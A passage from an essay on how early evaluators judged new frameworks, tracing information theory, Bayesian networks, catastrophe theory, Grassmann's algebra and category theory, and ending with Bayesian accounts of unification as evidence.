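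Like von Neumann with Nash equilibrium, Doob understood the result but missed its promise, which is further evidence against Haufe's claim about speed. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973), a colleague of Shannon's at Bell, calls Shannon's paper "something of a delayed-action bomb", but the delay he describes lasted only a few years. By 1950 another colleague, S. O. Rice, had shown for two kinds of random code that the chance of an error can fall exponentially with block length. In 1953 Brockway McMillan published a rigorous treatment of the basic theorems, and Aleksandr Khinchin published another in the Soviet Union. Pierce says that mathematicians became convinced around then that Shannon had done something important. Andrey Kolmogorov, who had put probability theory on its modern footing, ran an informal seminar on Shannon's ideas in 1954, although Soviet authorities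 classed the subject with cybernetics, "a false science of obscurantists".

Shannon extended the framework himself. In 1949 he published a theory of secret writing, proving that a perfectly unbreakable cipher needs a key with at least as many binary digits as the message has bits of information. In 1951 he estimated the entropy of printed English at about 1 bit per letter by having a person guess each next letter of a text. John Kelly, also at Bell, found a use that had little to do with telephones. He showed in 1956 that if a gambler receives tips over a noisy line and bets to make the stake grow as fast as possible in the long run, the growth rate can be read as the capacity of that line.

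Information theory's popularity grew even faster than its results. Pierce judged most of the papers on it through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. He also reports that, in the opinion of competent people, the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought he already knew what Shannon had done and never found out. In a 1956 editorial called "The Bandwagon", quoted by Noll in *Claude E. Shannon*, Shannon warned that information theory had perhaps been "ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Shannon added that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. The blog post *raising the bar* (2004) quotes another passage, in which he says the subject "has certainly been sold, if not oversold" and asks colleagues to publish a few first-rate research papers instead of many half-finished ones.

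The warning proved right in psychology, where researchers in the 1950s used Shannon's measures to study how people perceive patterns and estimate proportions, and how long they take to choose among several responses. According to *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, a paper on models of human decision-making, these uses declined within a couple of decades, partly because it was hard to quantify how uncertain people feel and to connect uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are for them. Pierce had been blunter in a 1961 book, calling much of this work "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas", as quoted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016).

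The difference fairly clearly arose because an engineer knows what messages a line must carry and can choose the code, so the theorem about capacity applies. Pierce objected to early attempts to calculate how many bits per second the human eye and ear take in, because nature has already fixed the encoding there and nobody knew the details of the source or of what the brain needs from it. Researchers could compute an entropy for almost any data, but the theorem did not apply when they could not choose the code. Some of the psychological work was still good, but counting enthusiastic papers in 1956 would have overstated the framework's prospects in psychology and given little indication of its prospects in engineering.

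### Forty-five years to practical codes

The delay was in finding codes that machines could decode at rates near capacity. In 1973 Pierce thought error-correcting codes most useful in "rare special cases", such as signals from the Mariner spacecraft. He recalled that engineers had hoped to get answers by turning a mathematical crank, but that this had mostly failed on real problems. He valued information theory more for separating the possible from the impossible, as the laws of thermodynamics do. Ingenious people had stopped inventing transmission schemes that resembled perpetual-motion machines.

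Andrew Viterbi, who designed one of the most widely used decoders, describes the intervening attempts to reach capacity in the collection by Golomb and colleagues. Algebraic codes were elegant and sometimes useful but fell far short. Another approach searched step by step for the most likely message, but the computation became unmanageable above a certain rate, which on very noisy channels was only about half of capacity. Viterbi's method from the late 1960s made short codes practical, and they became the usual choice for satellite and other wireless links. In the 1970s engineers nested one code inside another and came closer to capacity, but still did not reach it.

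Robert Gallager had already found the solution, or most of it, in the early 1960s. His low-density parity-check codes require many small groups of digits each to contain an even number of 1s. The decoder starts with a probability for each digit, based on the received signal, and then uses the groups to revise these probabilities. Suppose that a group contains three digits, and that the decoder is 90% sure that one of them is 1 and 90% sure that another is 0. The third must then be 1 if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The decoder combines the estimates for each digit from all of its groups, then repeats the process with the updated probabilities. Each step takes little computation because the groups are small.

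Coding theorists largely forgot Gallager's codes for about thirty years. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and a third co-author announced turbo codes, which came close to Shannon's limit. A turbo encoder sends the message with two sets of check digits. A simple code computes one set from the digits in their original order and the other from the same digits in shuffled order. Each code is weak alone but easy to decode. The receiver has a decoder for each code, and the two take turns, each starting from the probabilities the other has just calculated. The shuffling makes the combination behave like one long random code, the kind Shannon had proved to be good. The success set off a search for similar methods, and David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes during the 1990s. By early 2002, Golomb reports, some systems operated within 0.005 decibels of the limit.

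Viterbi gives two reasons why this took so long. The computers of the 1960s could not run what then seemed complex algorithms, and researchers of the time preferred to prove theorems first and try applications later. Gallager's codes fit both explanations, since simulations on modern machines revealed their quality. Neither reason has much to do with the value of Shannon's framework, which had made it possible since 1948 to calculate how much room for improvement remained. An evaluator who demanded practical codes near capacity before recognising that value would have waited until 1993 for no good reason. Still, it would have been badly wrong to promise such codes soon, and Shannon openly acknowledged the difficulty in his 1948 paper.

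### Fewer numbers through a graph

Researchers building expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s wanted programs to reproduce the judgment of specialists, such as physicians, who are often unsure. Probability was the obvious way to represent that uncertainty, but it seemed to need too many numbers. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values, so a full description of their probabilities needs 1,023 numbers (the last follows because they add up to 1). Thirty variables need over a billion, far more than a doctor could provide.

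A Bayesian network avoids the difficulty because its diagram records only direct dependence. An arrow runs into each variable from each of its parents, usually its direct causes, and there is no way to follow the arrows round in a circle. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete set of answers is the product of one entry from each table:

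p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This equation is called factorisation. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents needs four numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values. Ten yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need at most 35 numbers, because at least one variable must have no parents and another can have at most one. Each further variable adds at most four numbers instead of doubling the total. However, each missing arrow represents an assumption that one variable does not depend directly on another, and if that assumption is false, the network's answers may be wrong.

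Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who did most to develop the method, liked to illustrate it with burglar alarms. A burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and an earthquake may also lead to a report on the radio:

burglary → alarm ← earthquake → radio report

With this diagram the four variables need 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 8 numbers instead of 15. The diagram also shows which facts are relevant to which others. News of an earthquake on the radio makes it more likely that the alarm is ringing, but if we already know that there was an earthquake, the news doesn't change that probability. Burglary and earthquake are independent until we learn that the alarm is ringing, when evidence for one makes the other less necessary to explain the alarm.

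Pearl's rule for reading off such facts is called d-separation. A variable on a path between two others blocks the path if we know its value, unless both of the path's arrows at that variable point into it. In that case, it blocks the path only if we know neither its value nor that of any variable it leads to. When every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the evidence, whatever numbers are in the tables. An expert can therefore check the assumptions behind a network before supplying any probabilities.

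The last ingredient is a way to calculate, and belief propagation does this by having each variable exchange short messages with its neighbours only. In the alarm example, with invented numbers, burglary and earthquake each have a probability of 1%, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. The radio reports an earthquake with probability 0.5 if there was one and 0.001 if there wasn't. If we know only that the alarm rang, the probability of a burglary is about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that probability falls to about 1.2%.

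- The radio variable sends the earthquake variable the pair (0.5, 0.001), the probabilities of the report with and without an earthquake.
- The earthquake variable multiplies these by its own 0.01 and 0.99, finds that an earthquake is now 83% likely, and passes this on to the alarm.
- The alarm variable sends the burglary variable the pair (1, 0.83), the probabilities of the ringing with and without a burglary.
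- The burglary variable multiplies these by 0.01 and 0.99, and a burglary comes out at 1.2%.

Pearl proved that these messages give the exact answer if the diagram has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. Messages then need to travel no further than the length of the longest path through the diagram.

### The fight over probability

When Pearl was developing these ideas, the leading alternative was the certainty factor. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised it in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis. Heckerman (2016) describes in *The Certainty-Factor Model* how it became the standard treatment of uncertainty in systems built from if-then rules. Each rule has a number from −1, meaning the evidence rules out the conclusion, to 1, meaning the evidence confirms it completely. If two rules support the same conclusion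 with strengths x and y, the program combines them as x + y − xy, so two factors of 0.5 make 0.75.

Certainty factors were easy to use, but the rules they were attached to run in one direction. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" keeps its strength when the radio reports an earthquake, unless the programmer adds an exception. Pearl was dissatisfied with this. Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, recounts that a 1976 paper by the psychologist David Rumelhart, on how people read, convinced Pearl that reasoning must combine evidence from below with expectations from above, which certainty factors could not do.

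Most of the field opposed using probability. David Heckerman came to Stanford in the early 1980s after six years of training in physics and was surprised to hear from his teachers that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty (Heckerman 2023, *Heckerthoughts*). Critics said that a full set of probabilities was infeasible and that the only alternative was the false assumption that all symptoms are independent once the disease is known. Eric Horvitz, then also a Stanford student, remembers that the larger community treated probability as "a foreign antigen", a throwback to number-crunching with little relevance to the way people reason with symbols (Horvitz 2012, *Reflections about Judea Pearl and his Contributions*).

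A few outsiders quickly recognised the value of Pearl's early papers. David Spiegelhalter, a British statistician working on medical decisions, writes in a memoir printed alongside Nilsson's that papers by Pearl from 1982 and 1983 came as a shock. He found the ideas so fundamental and beautiful that he doubted his own group could add anything, though in 1988 he and Steffen Lauritzen published a method that gives exact answers for diagrams with loops. Spiegelhalter already thought in probabilities and had been struggling with the same problem, so he needed less persuading than Pearl's colleagues in artificial intelligence.

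Between 1985 and the early 1990s, two developments changed the majority's mind. One was a series of results that undermined the rival on its own terms. In early 1985 Heckerman, while assisting in one of Shortliffe's courses, wondered whether certainty factors were probabilities in disguise. Let λ be the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. He tried the conversion

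CF = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1)

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of λ = 3 gets a certainty factor of 0.5. Two independent pieces of such evidence have λ = 9 and a combined factor of 0.8, close to MYCIN's 0.75. Heckerman then proved that only the likelihood ratio, or a rescaling of it, has all the properties Shortliffe had said any measure of changing belief should have. Certainty factors therefore either agreed with probability or violated their inventor's own requirements. Schocken and Kleindorfer (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language*, also gave Bayesian interpretations of certainty factors and other rival methods. Shortliffe took Heckerman's result well and lent him papers to help him write it up. Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of the older model's limitations.

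Working programs were the other development. According to Heckerman, critics were still in the majority after these proofs, and their main remaining complaint was that nobody had built a successful expert system with probabilities. He, Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani built Pathfinder, which helped diagnose lymph node diseases from microscope slides. The first version assumed that symptoms were independent, which critics had dismissed as unrealistic, but it worked well enough for its builders to start a company. A version with more than 60 diseases and 100 features would have required almost ten thousand probabilities from Nathwani, even under that assumption. Heckerman let him group the diseases that a feature did not distinguish and give one set of probabilities for the whole group, and used networks for the features that depended on one another. The resulting program was accurate.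 A second company followed, and Microsoft bought it in the early 1990s to get Heckerman's colleagues.

Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, brought the theory together and presented it in terms that researchers in artificial intelligence used. Two years later Gregory Cooper, another of the Stanford group, proved that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that handled every network quickly would therefore also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the result to approximate answers. A network can therefore require few probabilities and still make the calculations impractically slow. The running time of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method, for instance, grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster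 of variables it has to treat together.

Cooper's theorem did little to slow the framework, though a pessimist might have thought it vindicated the critics of the 1970s. It had little effect because it concerns the worst networks, and those people drew for diagnosis were usually manageable. An evaluator in 1990 could not have learned from any theorem how often networks would be manageable; the evidence for that came from programs like Pathfinder.

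### When to start the clock

How long Bayesian networks took to show their worth depends on when one starts counting. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced similar diagrams around 1920, long before artificial intelligence, in what he called path analysis, and Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, start their history with him. Wright drew arrows from causes to effects and put a number on each. In the simplest case, the correlation between two quantities is found by multiplying the numbers along each path that joins them and adding up the products. A single path with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 gives a correlation of 0.2. His diagrams remained a specialist's tool for decades. Counted from Wright, Bayesian networks took some seventy years to catch on, even longer than Nash equilibrium did.

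But Wright's method was about correlations between measured quantities. D-separation, message passing and the expert systems to use them in came later, from Pearl and his contemporaries, who were answering a question that many people were asking at the time. Heckerman says Pearl began the work after hearing the decision analyst Ron Howard talk about a related kind of diagram, but Pearl credits Rumelhart. The table below counts from 1985, when Pearl settled on the name "Bayesian network". Counting from his 1982 paper would add three years.

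| Years since the start | Information theory (1948) | Bayesian networks (1985) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Entropy, capacity and the theorem on noisy channels, with a proof that good codes exist. One exact code, for artificial noise. | Factorisation and exact message passing on diagrams without loops. Most of the field is hostile to probability. |
| 5 | Rigorous proofs by mathematicians, and applications to secrecy and printed English. Psychologists are enthusiastic. | d-separation, Pearl's book, an exact method for diagrams with loops and Cooper's hardness result. Pathfinder works. |
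| 10 | A specialist journal and Kelly's result on betting. Shannon has warned of overselling. No practical code is near capacity. | Companies sell diagnostic systems, and artificial intelligence has largely accepted probability. |
| 40 | Codes are standard on satellite links but still short of capacity. Psychologists have mostly moved on, and Gallager's codes are forgotten. | Graphical models are established in artificial intelligence, statistics and the study of causes, though many machine-learning courses omit the basics. |

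The bottom right-hand entry draws on Heckerman, who noticed in 2023 that many of the concepts in his memoir no longer appear in modern courses. Newer methods may have displaced them. By contrast, in a tribute to Pearl in *AI's Hall of Fame* (Wang, 2011), Horvitz placed them at the center of a 25-year "rolling revolution" in the field. After forty years of use, it is still unclear how much the framework will matter in the long run.

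At year five there was already a good case for both frameworks, because each solved a problem that its field recognised as important. Engineers wanted to know how much information a noisy line could carry, and builders of expert systems wanted to handle uncertainty without having to specify a billion numbers. Economists in 1951 had no comparable question that Nash equilibrium answered. Someone judging either framework at that point could have seen this, but not the use described next.

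### Decoding as inference

In the mid-1990s coding theorists realised that they had been using Pearl's algorithm without knowing it. A decoder has to infer causes, the digits of the message, from their noisy effects, the received signals. This is the same problem as inferring a disease from symptoms. McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, drew the Bayesian network of a turbo code, with arrows from the message digits to both sets of check digits and from all of these to their noisy copies. When they applied Pearl's rules, updating the two sets of check digits alternately, they obtained the exact steps of the turbo decoder.

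Other choices of network gave other decoders. MacKay and Neal had already pointed out that Gallager's algorithm from the 1960s was a form of belief propagation. With hindsight, Viterbi's decoder was another, as was a method for tracking a hidden process through time that statisticians and engineers had found several times. McEliece and colleagues derived new decoders from the networks of other codes, and these worked remarkably well. Researchers in artificial intelligence and information theory had not known what the other group was doing. Pearl's algorithm had been familiar in artificial intelligence for a decade, but information theorists had barely heard of it.

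The connection did not explain why turbo codes work. The network of a turbo code is full of loops, and Pearl's proof covers only networks without them. In a loop, a message can come back to the variable that sent it and be counted as fresh evidence. The exact method of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter did not help, because for the original turbo codes it would have had to treat 16,384 variables as a single cluster. Yet passing messages around the loops repeatedly gave nearly optimal results in experiments. McEliece and colleagues guessed that there were undiscovered theorems about such cases, with applications far beyond coding. Weiss and Freeman (1999) proved one in *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology*. If all the variables follow bell-shaped distributions and the messages settle down, the averages they give are exactly right, regardless of the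 number of loops. Turbo codes use binary digits, so the theorem does not cover them.

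## Which frameworks did early judges get wrong?

Nash equilibrium, information theory and Bayesian networks all succeeded, so they cannot show whether unfruitful frameworks look any different when new. Certainty factors and the use of information theory in psychology attracted misplaced enthusiasm, but neither had a theorem that fitted its use. Catastrophe theory is a harder case because in the mid-1970s it had a deep theorem, applications from optics to psychiatry and distinguished supporters. The mathematician René Thom had devised it in the 1960s, and Christopher Zeeman named and popularized it. By the end of the 1980s, most fields outside mathematics and physics had dropped it.

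### Seven ways to change suddenly

Thom considered systems that settle at the lowest nearby value of some quantity, called the potential, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. Outside influences, called control variables, slowly reshape the valley. If the valley disappears, the ball rolls quickly into another one. Thom called such a jump a catastrophe.

*Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* sets out the strict conditions under which Thom's theorem applies. The system must settle to a minimum of its potential so fast that we can ignore how it gets there. There can be at most four control variables, and the type of jump must be structurally stable, meaning that a tiny change in the potential doesn't alter it. Under these conditions there are only seven types of jump, if we count two as the same whenever a smooth change of variables turns one into the other. One control variable allows only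 the fold, a second adds the cusp, a third adds three more types, and a fourth adds the last two.

The potential u⁴/4, whose valley has an unusually flat bottom at u = 0, shows why the list is so short. There are infinitely many ways to disturb it, and almost all of them change its shape. But near u = 0, after a suitable change of variable, each disturbance has the same effect as adding some multiple of u² and some multiple of u. Two numbers therefore describe everything that can happen there. Bernard Malgrange and John Mather proved the theorem in the 1960s.

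### A jump in the cusp model

Those two numbers are the control variables of the cusp. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, writes its potential as

V = u⁴/4 + au²/2 + bu

The system rests where the slope of V is zero, so

u³ + au + b = 0

If 4a³ + 27b² is negative, this equation has three solutions. The outer two are valleys, and the middle one is the hilltop between them. If that expression is positive, the only solution is a valley. When a = −3, there are two valleys as long as b is between −2 and 2.

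| b | Upper valley | Lower valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | u = 2.10 | none |
| −2 | u = 2 | appears at u = −1 |
| 0 | u = 1.73 | u = −1.73 |
| 1 | u = 1.53 | u = −1.88 |
| 2 | disappears at u = 1 | u = −2 |
| 3 | none | u = −2.10 |

As b rises steadily from −3, the state u slides down from 2.10 to 1, and then any further increase in b makes it drop to about −2. If b falls again, the state stays in the lower valley until b reaches −2, where it jumps from −1 up to 2. This dependence on the direction in which b changes is called hysteresis. If a is positive, there is only one valley, and u changes smoothly as b changes.

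### From heartbeats to prison riots

Zeeman built a toy in which two rubber bands pull at the edge of a cardboard disc that turns on a pivot. Moving the free end of one band usually turns the disc smoothly, but at certain points the disc suddenly swings round.

He then applied the same mathematics to living things and institutions. In his model of the heartbeat, u is the length of a muscle fibre. A second, slower equation changes b according to that length. This drives the fibre repeatedly round the hysteresis loop, so that it contracts at one jump and relaxes at the other. In his model of stock exchanges, u is the rate at which the share index rises or falls, −b is the excess demand for shares and −a depends on the proportion of the market that speculators hold. Falling demand slows the market gradually when speculators hold little of it, but ends in a crash when they hold a lot. The crash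 discourages speculation, which takes the market back to the smooth region, so the recovery is slow.

Zeeman's 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, begins by modelling a dog's behaviour with two controls, rage and fear. A dog that feels both strongly will either attack or flee but is unlikely to do anything in between. With threat and cost as the controls, the same model describes a nation that makes one concession after another and then suddenly declares war. Zeeman modelled anorexia with the butterfly, a catastrophe with four controls, in which reassurance creates a third state between fasting and gorging. With several colleagues, he also modelled disturbances at Gartree Prison in England in 1972. They measured the prisoners' "alienation" by adding up punishments and segregation, and "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits.

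An evaluator of catastrophe theory in 1976 would have seen nearly every encouraging sign. Its central theorem was difficult and correct. Zeeman could show that van der Waals's equation for gases and liquids, Euler's eighteenth-century work on buckling beams and the bright curve that sunlight makes in a coffee cup all involved the same few shapes. The physicist Michael Berry had used the theory to predict new results about light and fluid flow and had confirmed them by experiment. Zeeman expected the most important uses to be in biology and the social sciences, where other mathematics had proved ineffective, but he added that only experiments over the coming decade could show the method's worth.

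### The critique and the replies

The mathematicians Héctor Sussmann and Raphael Zahler attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977 and at greater length in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), which took Isnard and Zeeman's war model as its main example. Sussmann had already published a preliminary critique, *Catastrophe Theory*, in which he admitted to a "neo-positivist, Popperian" view of science, which values theories for making predictions that could fail.

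They argued first that such models only restate the fact that sudden changes occur. This is largely true of the dog model, because Zeeman assumed that an angry, frightened dog has two likely responses, and the folded surface depicts that assumption. He conceded that the model did not yet explain the behaviour. But the cusp also implies that anyone who observes two modes of behaviour should expect hysteresis. Zeeman inferred that a fish guarding a nest should chase an intruder past the point where it would turn and fight if it were fleeing home. A biologist could test this and find it false.

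The second complaint was that the applications used no deep mathematics and that Thom's theorem was of little use to a modeller. Anyone can draw a folded surface without it. Smooth stretching of the variables makes no difference to the theorem, so it cannot be used to predict how much threat starts a war. It also holds only near the special point. Zeeman had claimed far more, writing that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". In the same article he admitted that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between repeating cycles, as opposed to states of rest.

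Ian Stewart, a Warwick mathematician and one of the theory's ablest defenders, gave up this larger claim in a report for the US Navy. *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983) prints his view that the theorem picks out the more fundamental sudden changes, not all possible ones, and that these are sensible shapes to try first. He also pointed out that most statistical methods test for straight-line relationships. Points on a semicircle, for example, can have zero correlation even though one coordinate determines the other. That is a good argument for using curved models, but it doesn't support the cusp in particular.

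Sussmann and Zahler also called the hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched. The theorem requires a potential, a quantity that the system minimises, and it is unclear what that would be for a nation at war. Zeeman answered that governments keep adjusting their policies to gain public support. The difficulty is serious in economics. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, is sympathetic to the theory but accepts that many economic models have no potential. He also notes that many applications treated time as a control variable, which the theory does not allow. Thom replied that a catastrophe can be embedded in a larger system that includes time, but it is hard to check in practice whether this works.

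Critics also attacked the use of data to support catastrophe models. Rosser finds most of their criticism of the prison study valid, since its variables were arbitrary and its statistics improper. The critics also argued that data can never confirm a cusp, because one can fit any surface to a set of points. As Rosser says, this objection would rule out testing any curved model. Statisticians were working on ways to test for a cusp, and Stewart cited studies of thyroid disease, territorial fish and visual perception that had compared catastrophe models with data. He agreed that there were few such studies, and thought it hard to hold all but two influences constant, as the cusp requires.

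Poston's *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978) reports that defenders of catastrophe theory wrote letters to *Nature* pointing out many errors and misquotations in the critique, and that Zahler's reply added new ones. But in 1983 Thom himself accepted that the criticism of the models as inadequate in practice was essentially well founded. He had always cared more about using the theory to understand form than about fitting numbers.

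### Deduced or assumed

Stewart's report explains better than either side's polemics why catastrophe theory did well in physics and badly elsewhere. In physics, researchers start from equations they already trust and deduce that a catastrophe occurs. For example, Euler's beam theory has a potential energy, from which the cusp can be derived, and elasticity theory supplies the numbers. In social science, researchers observed a jump and assumed a cusp. The widely admired theorem therefore supported the conclusions in physics but gave very little support to those in social science. Psychologists had much the same problem when they applied Shannon's theorem.

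A reader could have noticed this in 1976, because Zeeman's article contains both kinds of example. The test would have been imperfect, since nobody had deduced from established theory that people play Nash equilibria either, and early experiments went badly for that prediction. But once someone writes down the payoffs of a game, Nash's definition picks out particular strategies that the modeller did not put in, whereas the dog model produces little more than the two responses it started with.

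The Navy report also shows how a careful evaluator could judge such a framework. Johnson and Lacher advised against paying for more work on the basic mathematics, which was essentially finished. They recommended supporting applications to social science for three to five years, but only if the researchers named their variables, planned how to measure them and collected data. Their warning signs included any proposal "to solve major problems or understand complex phenomena with relatively little effort".

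Rosser thinks that economists over-reacted against catastrophe theory. The only economic application that Zahler and Sussmann attacked in 1977 was Zeeman's stock-market model. They called it unscientific because its trend-following traders lacked rational expectations, meaning that they did not make the best use of what they knew. Many financial economists would have agreed at the time. The Dow Jones index fell by 22% on 19 October 1987, and models that include trend-followers later became common. Economists now cite Zeeman's model again for its insight that such traders make markets unstable. Rosser makes a strong case that the 1977 criticism was bad, but a weaker one for rehabilitating the framework, since the newer models mostly do without catastrophe theory. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope*, an article in *Australian Economic Papers*, gives economists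 a step-by-step guide to the theory and concludes that it has limited relevance to their models.

The mathematics is still used as part of singularity theory, which the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold and others extended well beyond Thom's seven types. Physicists use it to describe the bright curves formed by focused light, and ecologists use fold and cusp models of fisheries and forest pests, often without calling them catastrophe theory. Thom's framework was fruitful, but in a much smaller area than its promoters claimed.

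### Grassmann's unread algebra

Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, had the opposite experience. His *Die lineale Ausdehnungslehre* (1844) contained much of what students now learn as linear algebra, in any number of dimensions. It also introduced a new way to multiply directed quantities, in which anything multiplied by itself gives zero and swapping two factors changes the sign. If e₁ is a step east and e₂ is a step north, then

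(3e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + 2e₂) = 6e₁e₂ + e₂e₁ = 5e₁e₂

and 5 is the area of the parallelogram with these two sides. The same rules give volumes in three dimensions and their counterparts in higher ones.

August Möbius, whose own geometry was close to Grassmann's, declined to review Grassmann's book and could not understand its philosophical passages. Carl Friedrich Gauss replied that he had done partly similar work decades earlier and had no time to learn the peculiar terminology. Ernst Kummer, asked by the Prussian education ministry about a later essay of Grassmann's, reported that it contained good material in a deficient form, and Grassmann never got a university post. In 1864 the publisher disposed of about 600 copies of the book as waste paper.

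These men judged mainly the presentation, which was very poor. Grassmann began with philosophy and general definitions, which readers had to work through before reaching a familiar problem. There was better evidence in his 1840 examination essay on the tides, which used his methods to shorten known calculations, but it remained unpublished until the twentieth century. William Rowan Hamilton, who had invented a rival algebra for geometry, read the book in the early 1850s and admired it. Like Spiegelhalter when he read Pearl, he was already working on the same problem. Wider recognition began in the late 1860s. Giuseppe Peano built on Grassmann's ideas in 1888 when he gave the first axioms for vector spaces, and Élie Cartan used Grassmann's multiplication in his calculus of differential forms around 1900.

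### Category theory and the charge of triviality

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced category theory in *General Theory of Natural Equivalences* (1945) to define exactly what mathematicians meant by a "natural" correspondence. A category consists of objects, such as all vector spaces, and arrows between them, such as all linear maps, with a rule for combining arrows. A functor maps one category to another and preserves how arrows combine.

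A linear rule turns each point (x, y) of the plane into a number. The usual way to match points with linear rules depends on an arbitrary choice of basic steps. With the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (1, 0) goes with the rule "take x", but with (2, 0) and (0, 1), it goes with "take x/4". We can also match each point with the instruction "apply the rule to this point", which turns every linear rule into a number and requires no choice of steps. Under Eilenberg and Mac Lane's definition, the second correspondence is natural and the first is not.

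Mathematicians often repeat two topologists' verdicts on the paper that introduced category theory. Paul Smith supposedly said that he had never read a more trivial paper, while Norman Steenrod supposedly said that none had influenced his thinking more. Both remarks come from later recollections, so the wording is uncertain. People also have a reason to retell Smith's remark because category theory succeeded, but they rarely repeat such remarks about papers that really were trivial.

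If the reports are right, the two men were judging different parts of the paper. Its proofs are easy, and a reader who wanted hard theorems would have found almost none. By that standard, catastrophe theory was much more promising. Steenrod, however, had a use for the definitions. He and Eilenberg were writing axioms for homology, a method of telling shapes apart by attaching algebraic structures to them, and functors let them state what every version of the method had in common. Mathematicians in other fields took up categories in earnest after Alexander Grothendieck used them to reorganise a large part of algebra in 1957. Mac Lane later recalled that he and Eilenberg had expected their paper to be the only one the subject would need.

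## Is unexpected unification an early sign of fruitfulness?

Unification means showing that facts or problems people thought were separate follow from one structure. Some frameworks that lasted unified separate subjects early on. But catastrophe theory also seemed broad in the 1970s, when the same few shapes turned up in optics, engineering and animal behaviour, and that breadth impressed and misled its admirers. Philosophers of science have worked out fairly exactly when unification should count as evidence, though mostly for theories about the physical world.

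### How a link between facts becomes evidence

The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold proposed a measure of unification in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003). He works in the Bayesian tradition, which treats confidence as a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. On his account, a hypothesis unifies two facts if it makes one of them informative about the other. The information, in bits, that a fact p gives about a fact q is

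I(p, q) = log₂ [Pr(q | p) / Pr(q)]

This is zero if the facts are independent. The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies them is the information they give about each other if h is true, minus the information they gave anyway:

U(p, q; h) = I(p, q | h) − I(p, q)

Suppose two facts, p and q, each have a probability of 0.1 and are nearly independent, so learning one hardly changes the probability of the other. Under h each fact still has a probability of 0.1, but they always occur together. Learning p then raises the probability of q from 0.1 to 1, which provides log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, of information about q. Without h, learning p provides almost no information about q, so the gain from h is also about 3.3 bits.

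Myrvold proved that the support two facts give a hypothesis is the support from each alone plus U. In the example neither fact alone favours h, so all the support comes from the link, and 3.3 bits multiply the probability of h by about ten. If h starts at 1%, Bayes's theorem puts it at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0099), or 9%, once both facts are known. (The factor is a little under ten because the small chance that h is true already connects the facts slightly.)

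Myrvold's main historical example is the choice between sun-centred and earth-centred astronomy. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the sky, and every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. In a basic earth-centred system, where Mars rides on a small circle that moves round a larger one, an astronomer can set these two periods separately. In a sun-centred system, Mars appears to move backwards when the earth overtakes it. The earth gains 1 − 1/1.88 = 0.468 of a lap on Mars each year, so it overtakes Mars every 1/0.468 = 2.14 years, and the 1.88-year period determines the 2.14-year one.

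Ptolemy's system got the same result by adding a rule that tied each planet's small circle to the sun. *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) uses coins to explain why a theory that needs such a rule gets less support. Suppose two reports list the same ten tosses in the same order. If both describe one fair coin, the match was certain, and if they describe two coins, its probability was 1 in 1,024. A third hypothesis is that there were two coins that happened to agree. The match makes this hypothesis 1,024 times more probable relative to the plain two-coin hypothesis, but it started out 1,024 times less probable, so the two end up equally probable.

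Some of Myrvold's critics think a theory should earn extra credit for providing a common explanation. He replies that a common explanation gives no support beyond the information it creates. But he allows that the prospect of deeper understanding can be a further reason to develop a theory, though not to accept it.

### When unification comes cheap

Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue in *Unification and Surprise* (2025) that Myrvold leaves out a kind of evidence, the discovery that a unified theory exists at all. For many pairs of phenomena, nobody could construct one. If researchers had good reason to expect such a failure and then find a unified theory that fits, the likeliest explanation may be that the correct theory is unified. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell made a similar point about Newton's law of gravity, which brought together three regularities in the planets'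 motions that had seemed unconnected. Whewell called the agreement "a most striking and surprising coincidence".

Let t be the probability, before the discovery, that the correct theory is unified. Let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the known data even if the correct theory is not unified. After the discovery, the probability that the correct theory is unified becomes

t / (t + (1 − t) × s)

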